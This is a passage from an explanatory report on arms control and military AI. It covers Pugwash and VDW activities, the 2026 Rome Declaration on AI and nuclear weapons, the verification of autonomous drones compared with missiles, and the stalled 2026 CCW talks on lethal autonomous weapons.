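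More information can make a crisis worse. If AI helps one state find another's missiles, it may make an agreement about them easier to verify, but it also makes the missiles easier to destroy. Their owner then has reason to hide them or to use them before losing them. The report therefore treats predictability and restraint as the purpose of arms control, and information as one means of achieving them.

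Older treaties are only a partial model for AI, which has many uses and comes largely from private companies. The report proposes several layers of rules instead of a single treaty, with each layer aimed at particular actors, uses or risks. These could include binding prohibitions, political promises, voluntary standards, confidence-building measures, export controls and industry codes. The rules should cover military uses of AI but not most AI development. Priority would go to uses that could hand over nuclear decisions to AI, shorten the time for making them, corrupt information, or help one side destroy the other's nuclear forces.

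Some of the suggested safeguards are practical. States could authenticate orders more strongly, install technical interlocks that block an action unless certain conditions hold, and make failures visible. They could also restrict silent software updates, promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems, and disclose which functions they give to AI. Restricting silent updates would address part of the verification problem that Alwardt and Polle described, but outsiders would still need a way to detect updates.

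The report proposes that states agree early on a few basic norms without waiting for verification, above all that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This is bolder than the Council's advice to reach common understandings before setting rules, and closer to the spirit of preventive arms control. But by the report's own reasoning, the norm is too weak to guarantee meaningful control. The commander with four minutes to choose would satisfy it. A stronger rule would have to protect the time and independent information that people need to decide, and governments are unlikely to let outsiders check either.

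### The laureates' assembly and the Rome Declaration

Pugwash was an organising partner of a Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war, held from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 attendees, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hallberg gave a keynote speech. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* lists Neuneck only as one of eight Pugwash participants.

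The participants adopted what became known as the Rome Declaration, published as Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Its six principles amount to the following demands:

- Governments and AI developers should restrain the most destabilising uses of AI and share its benefits, so that it does not drive the next arms race.
- Developers should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and accept liability if the models do not follow them.
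- No automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.
- Governments, companies and international organisations should make a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI possible.
- Young people should receive education and support so that they can deal with these threats.
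- States should negotiate the complete elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

The treaty goes beyond the Chicago declaration, which called for dialogue and human control but no new treaty on AI. The participants did not define "reckless", so a government could agree to such a ban and insist that its own systems were not reckless. The declaration also called on nuclear powers to review how well their forces would withstand unauthorised control or manipulation by AI, which each could do without waiting for the others.

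The participants wanted shared means of verification and evaluation that would enable governments and companies to slow AI development together. They did not demand an immediate halt. They also opposed fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, unless people can monitor and stop it. A few days earlier, the Rome workshop had recommended rules for military uses only. The two proposals are compatible, but the slowdown would affect far more of the industry and require a much larger verification system.

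Speakers at the assembly discussed autonomous weapons and the danger of escalation at "machine speed". The declaration does not mention these weapons. Its general call for restraint might cover them, but the declaration proposes no ban on them and no rule on human control over conventional attacks. It is a statement by the assembly's participants, and the Pugwash Council has not adopted it as policy. Neuneck was present, but that is too little evidence to attribute to him a position on slowing AI.

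Pugwash has also announced a "Beijing meeting on Nuclear Risk Reduction and Disruptive Technologies" on its website. The title suggests that Chinese experts may have taken part, which would matter because China is a nuclear power and a leading developer of AI. But as of early August 2026, Pugwash's list of recent reports included none from Beijing, and Neuneck's part in the meeting is unknown.

### The VDW and AI

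In Germany, AI first appears as a side issue in the VDW's recent work on nuclear weapons. In *Die Verantwortung der Wissenschaft*, a VDW declaration of 2 April 2024, scientists and academics appealed to the Bundestag and the German government to reject a German or European bomb. The declaration mentions AI once, in brackets, among the new technologies that make nuclear war by accident or miscalculation more likely. The signatories call for new efforts to revive arms control treaties but propose nothing specific on AI. Neuneck was one of 26 first signatories and a contact for the declaration.

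The German Physical Society and the VDW held a symposium in Berlin on 9 July 2025 to mark the 70th anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and Neuneck gave one of the talks. According to the VDW, the computer scientist Karl Hans Bläsius also spoke, and participants discussed new security threats from AI as well as nuclear dangers and disarmament. Another anniversary event took place in Göttingen on 5 July. Its programme, NatWiss' *70 Jahre Russell-Einstein-Manifest* (2025), is about nuclear weapons and does not mention Neuneck or AI.

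The VDW devoted its annual conference in Berlin on 13 and 14 November 2025 to AI, a week after the Pugwash conference in Hiroshima. Its study groups on digitalisation and on European security organised it with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats. The announced speakers included Angela Kane, a former UN representative, and Brigadier General Volker Pötzsch. Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Knowledge Transfer on Peace and Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Neuneck as project leader and a grant of about €2,800.

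The organisers asked what responsibility the state, business and science have for peace and freedom in Europe. In VDW's *Veranstaltungen im Herbst 2025* (2025), they promised to discuss limits on AI as well as its potential in civilian, critical and military systems. Participants worked in parallel workshops and debated their proposals in a final plenary. The foundation's account does not mention a joint position on military AI or any particular proposal from Neuneck.

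The VDW's digitalisation group also wrote a book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir* ("Artificial Intelligence and Us"). VDW's *Newsletter 1 2026* (2026) announced a June 2026 discussion with the book's authors about the social effects of AI and responsibility in using it. The book is the VDW's most substantial text on AI, but it is the group's work and cannot be taken as evidence of Neuneck's views on weapons.

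In the September 2025 newsletter, Neuneck and the VDW's office objected to growing pressure on German scientists to take part in military research, which they called incompatible with open and free science. Two months later, the Berlin conference aimed to make scientific expertise more directly useful to the security sector. The objection and the conference's aim are compatible if scientists can advise on military AI without helping to build it, but that will often be difficult with software that moves easily between civilian and military use.

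## Where others disagree, and what the evidence shows

Neuneck and Pugwash came to AI from nuclear arms control, and other experts question how much of that experience applies to AI. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, one of the VDW's models, discussed this in Washington with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants found the comparison with nuclear weapons useful but incomplete. Private companies, not governments, lead the work on AI, a difference the Rome workshop also noted. Experts also understand the effects of nuclear weapons fairly well, while the risks of AI are uncertain and keep changing. Participants therefore warned that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material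 to weapons, might not work for AI. The Federation suggests developing norms and confidence-building measures step by step.

### Verification for missiles and for drones

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side told the other how many missiles it had and where they were, and gave each missile an identification number. Inspectors could make up to eighteen visits a year to check this information. An inspector looking for autonomous drones would have a much harder job.

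| Question for the inspector | Long-range missile | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| How many are there? | Satellites can photograph silos and submarine bases. | Small workshops can build thousands, partly from civilian parts. |
| Does it break the rules? | Inspectors can measure the missile and count its warheads. | A drone that needs human approval to attack can look the same as one that does not. |
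| Has the owner changed it? | A new type needs flight tests, which other countries can observe. | A software update takes minutes and changes nothing on the outside. |
| Who could make more? | A few plants under state control | Companies in many countries |
| Did the owner obey the rules in battle? | A launch is obvious. | Wreckage rarely shows whether a person chose the target. |

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, writes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 long-range launchers and China has about 550. He thinks states could verify a freeze at these levels mostly from a distance.

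But nuclear weapons were also hard to verify in some respects. In 1972 the Americans and Soviets limited launchers instead of warheads, largely because satellites could see launchers. For autonomous weapons, Jürgen Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud suggested in 2013 that inspectors could check the record of an attack. The army would store the operator's command and the data behind it, and give a treaty body a digital fingerprint of the file. If another country later complained, the army would have to produce the file, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would make it harder to invent an operator's command afterwards, but would not help if the army had faked the record from the start.

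Another answer is to agree on a rule first and work out how to verify it later. The Rome workshop report proposed this for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The best test of the idea is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors. Biology poses some of the same problems as software, since the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and a small culture can grow into a large stock.

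The Biological Weapons Convention has a mixed record. Most countries joined, and hardly any government now defends having such weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit to the programme until 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

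American officials found biological weapons easy to give up partly because they saw little military use for them in a country that had nuclear weapons. An unverified rule probably works best where states have little to gain by cheating. The Rome proposal may meet this condition, because few leaders want to leave a nuclear launch to a machine. A ban on autonomous drones would not, because armies expect an immediate advantage from them. Without verification, it would mostly restrain the countries that keep their word.

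People also disagree about whether to limit military uses of AI, as the Rome workshop report proposed, or to slow the development of advanced AI itself, as the laureates' assembly wanted. Limits on use leave civilian research alone and apply to weapons that governments already control. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that an army may be able to use a civilian model with little change, and that anyone who obtains a copy can run it. Development may also be easier to observe in one respect, because the most advanced models need large data centres full of specialised chips. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in such centres at over $400 billion. Inspectors could find the buildings, but they would still have to work out what the computers inside were doing.

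Slowing frontier AI development would do little about drones, which can run much smaller models. Limits on use are therefore more relevant to the weapons that have concerned Neuneck's research group and the CCW. Practical trials could show whether such limits are verifiable. The disarmament verification partnership in which Neuneck represents Germany develops methods for inspecting warheads before any treaty requires them. A similar exercise with drones could test whether inspectors can detect a forbidden software update without reading the source code.

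### A ban, rules on human control, or existing law

In 2020 the Bundestag's office for technology assessment published *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl 2020), a study that comes close to the early assessment Neuneck wants. The military case for these weapons is the one Alwardt and Polle described: faster reactions, fewer soldiers at risk and no radio link for an enemy to jam. Grünwald and Kehl report that some supporters also expect humanitarian benefits, since a machine might strike more precisely and would never act out of anger or revenge.

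How convincing this is depends on the target. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals and dives onto the source by itself. A radar set is fairly easy to recognise, and it can't surrender. Software that attacks people would have to make much harder judgements, as Wegmann pointed out.

The advantage of speed may also be short-lived. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Frank Sauer argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. He cites Altmann's warning that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack" if both opponents had them. If both armies react in seconds, neither gains much, and both lose the time in which someone might notice a mistake.

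There is little public evidence from combat to test either side's claims. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a treaty, wrote before the November talks that autonomous weapons "are already a reality" (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Yet Swissinfo reported that the ICRC and the UN could not confirm at a press conference whether anyone had ever used one. The two statements are compatible because weapons like the Harpy exist, but outsiders who see a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person approved the target.

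Grünwald and Kehl found that governments disagreed widely. Some wanted a ban, while others thought existing law was enough, expected humanitarian benefits, or believed they knew too little to regulate. Many campaigners and some states favoured meaningful human control. Under their version, the operator must have adequate information, a person must actively start the attack, and the people responsible must be answerable for the consequences. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that less human involvement can sometimes make an attack faster and more precise.

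A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would cover close-range defences such as MANTIS, which armies already rely on. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Opponents of a treaty say that humanitarian law already applies to any weapon. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the talks, Turkey's delegate says that the expert group's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and should not require constant direct human control. This position is consistent, but it lets each government decide how much control is enough.

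Explicit rules on human control look like the best of the three options. They would allow defences against incoming rockets and still set definite requirements for armies that use drones to attack people. Neuneck's preference is unclear. Armies could help to settle the humanitarian argument by publishing how often autonomous weapons and human operators hit the wrong target in the same conditions. That would not answer people who think it wrong in principle to let a machine decide whom to kill.

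### The CCW talks in 2026

States have discussed these weapons under the CCW since 2014, and any decision needs consensus. From 2024 an expert group under a Dutch chair drafted elements of a possible agreement. By December 2025 it had provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). More than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

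The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that these changes removed references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The final version also covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. The worst loss for preventive arms control is probably the removal of references to design and development, the stages at which Neuneck wants states to act.

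Support was broad in the General Assembly, where, unlike in the CCW, no single state has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a state to signing a treaty. During the CCW's review conference in Geneva the following month, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

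Russia blocked the agenda of the conference, held from 16 to 21 November, in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then weakened. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning they were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

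The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss government called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC's view seems more accurate, because Russia and the United States can still each veto a binding text in 2028, and the new mandate does not commit them to discussing prohibitions.

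Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as Norway did when it started the Oslo process that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do this if the CCW stays blocked. Russia and the United States could not veto strict rules in such talks, but they probably would not sign the treaty either. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about in a similar way, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because Russia had never joined. The objection from European defence would apply just as strongly to a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to sign.

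### Whether Track II talks change policy

If states with a veto will not negotiate, unofficial talks are one of the few ways left to change their minds. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case that Pugwash has done this. He uses Soviet sources and interviews to argue that contacts between scientists influenced Moscow's policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. Outsiders had trouble reaching Soviet leaders, but a leader they convinced could change course quickly. American scientists reached officials more easily, but those officials then had to win over Congress and the armed forces.

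The test ban gives some of the clearest evidence. In September 1962 Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to record tremors from underground tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. But Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and they could not agree. Khrushchev seems to have believed, partly because of a conversation between Jerome Wiesner and a Soviet scientist, that Kennedy would settle for about three inspections. He felt deceived when this proved wrong. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, so it needed no black boxes.

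Agreement to limit missile defence took longer. American scientists argued against such defences at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, but their Soviet colleagues resisted. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument in 1967 when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it. Five years later Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Evangelista gives the scientists part of the credit, as do Dickow and colleagues. But trouble with its own defences around Moscow and a new American system each also gave the Soviet Union a good reason to negotiate.

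Pugwash has had critics almost from the beginning. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the conferences as an instrument of Soviet propaganda. This was too harsh, since Soviet delegates also carried Western arguments home. A better objection is that governments listen to unofficial advice when they already want an agreement, so the advisers get credit for a change that would have happened anyway. Joseph Rotblat and other participants also wrote much of the early history. On balance, the evidence shows that Pugwash supplied usable ideas and helped each side understand the other's reasoning, but not that any treaty would have failed without it.

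No government appears to have acted on the Council's 2025 statements or the laureates' declarations of 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear powers to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command under human control, but nothing indicates that Pugwash influenced the resolution. In 2026 both the United States and Russia stated that humans remain in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. However, governments had already accepted this principle when the scientists called for it. Kimball's notes show that the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in 2022, and that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024.

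Kimball, who gave the speech at the laureates' assembly, considers a human "in the loop" necessary but clearly not enough. He wants early-warning AI to be physically separate from launch authority, and no AI used to choose nuclear targets. Governments show little sign of moving in this direction. The head of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Historians will need a government's internal papers to prove that private conversations have had any effect, and those papers usually stay closed for decades.

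The most detailed outside assessment of the Rome Declaration is Nikita Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026). Gryazin writes that the declaration gives the issue political momentum, but that its value depends on whether governments and companies turn its principles into practical safeguards. He considers the Chicago declaration of 2025 more specific about human control and time for decisions. He also thinks that AI and nuclear weapons need different instruments, because states can reduce and eventually eliminate warheads, whereas AI is already part of intelligence work, military planning and cyber operations.

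Gryazin takes the proposed treaty on AI in nuclear command seriously but expects it to take a long time. Meanwhile, he wants governments to adapt familiar measures that give leaders more time, such as hotlines, advance notice of exercises and lower readiness to launch. He especially likes the declaration's call for each nuclear power to review its safeguards against manipulation by AI, and wants states to repeat these reviews as the technology changes. He suggests that the five recognised nuclear powers use their existing forum to discuss human control, AI-related incidents and how to treat AI assessments in early warning.
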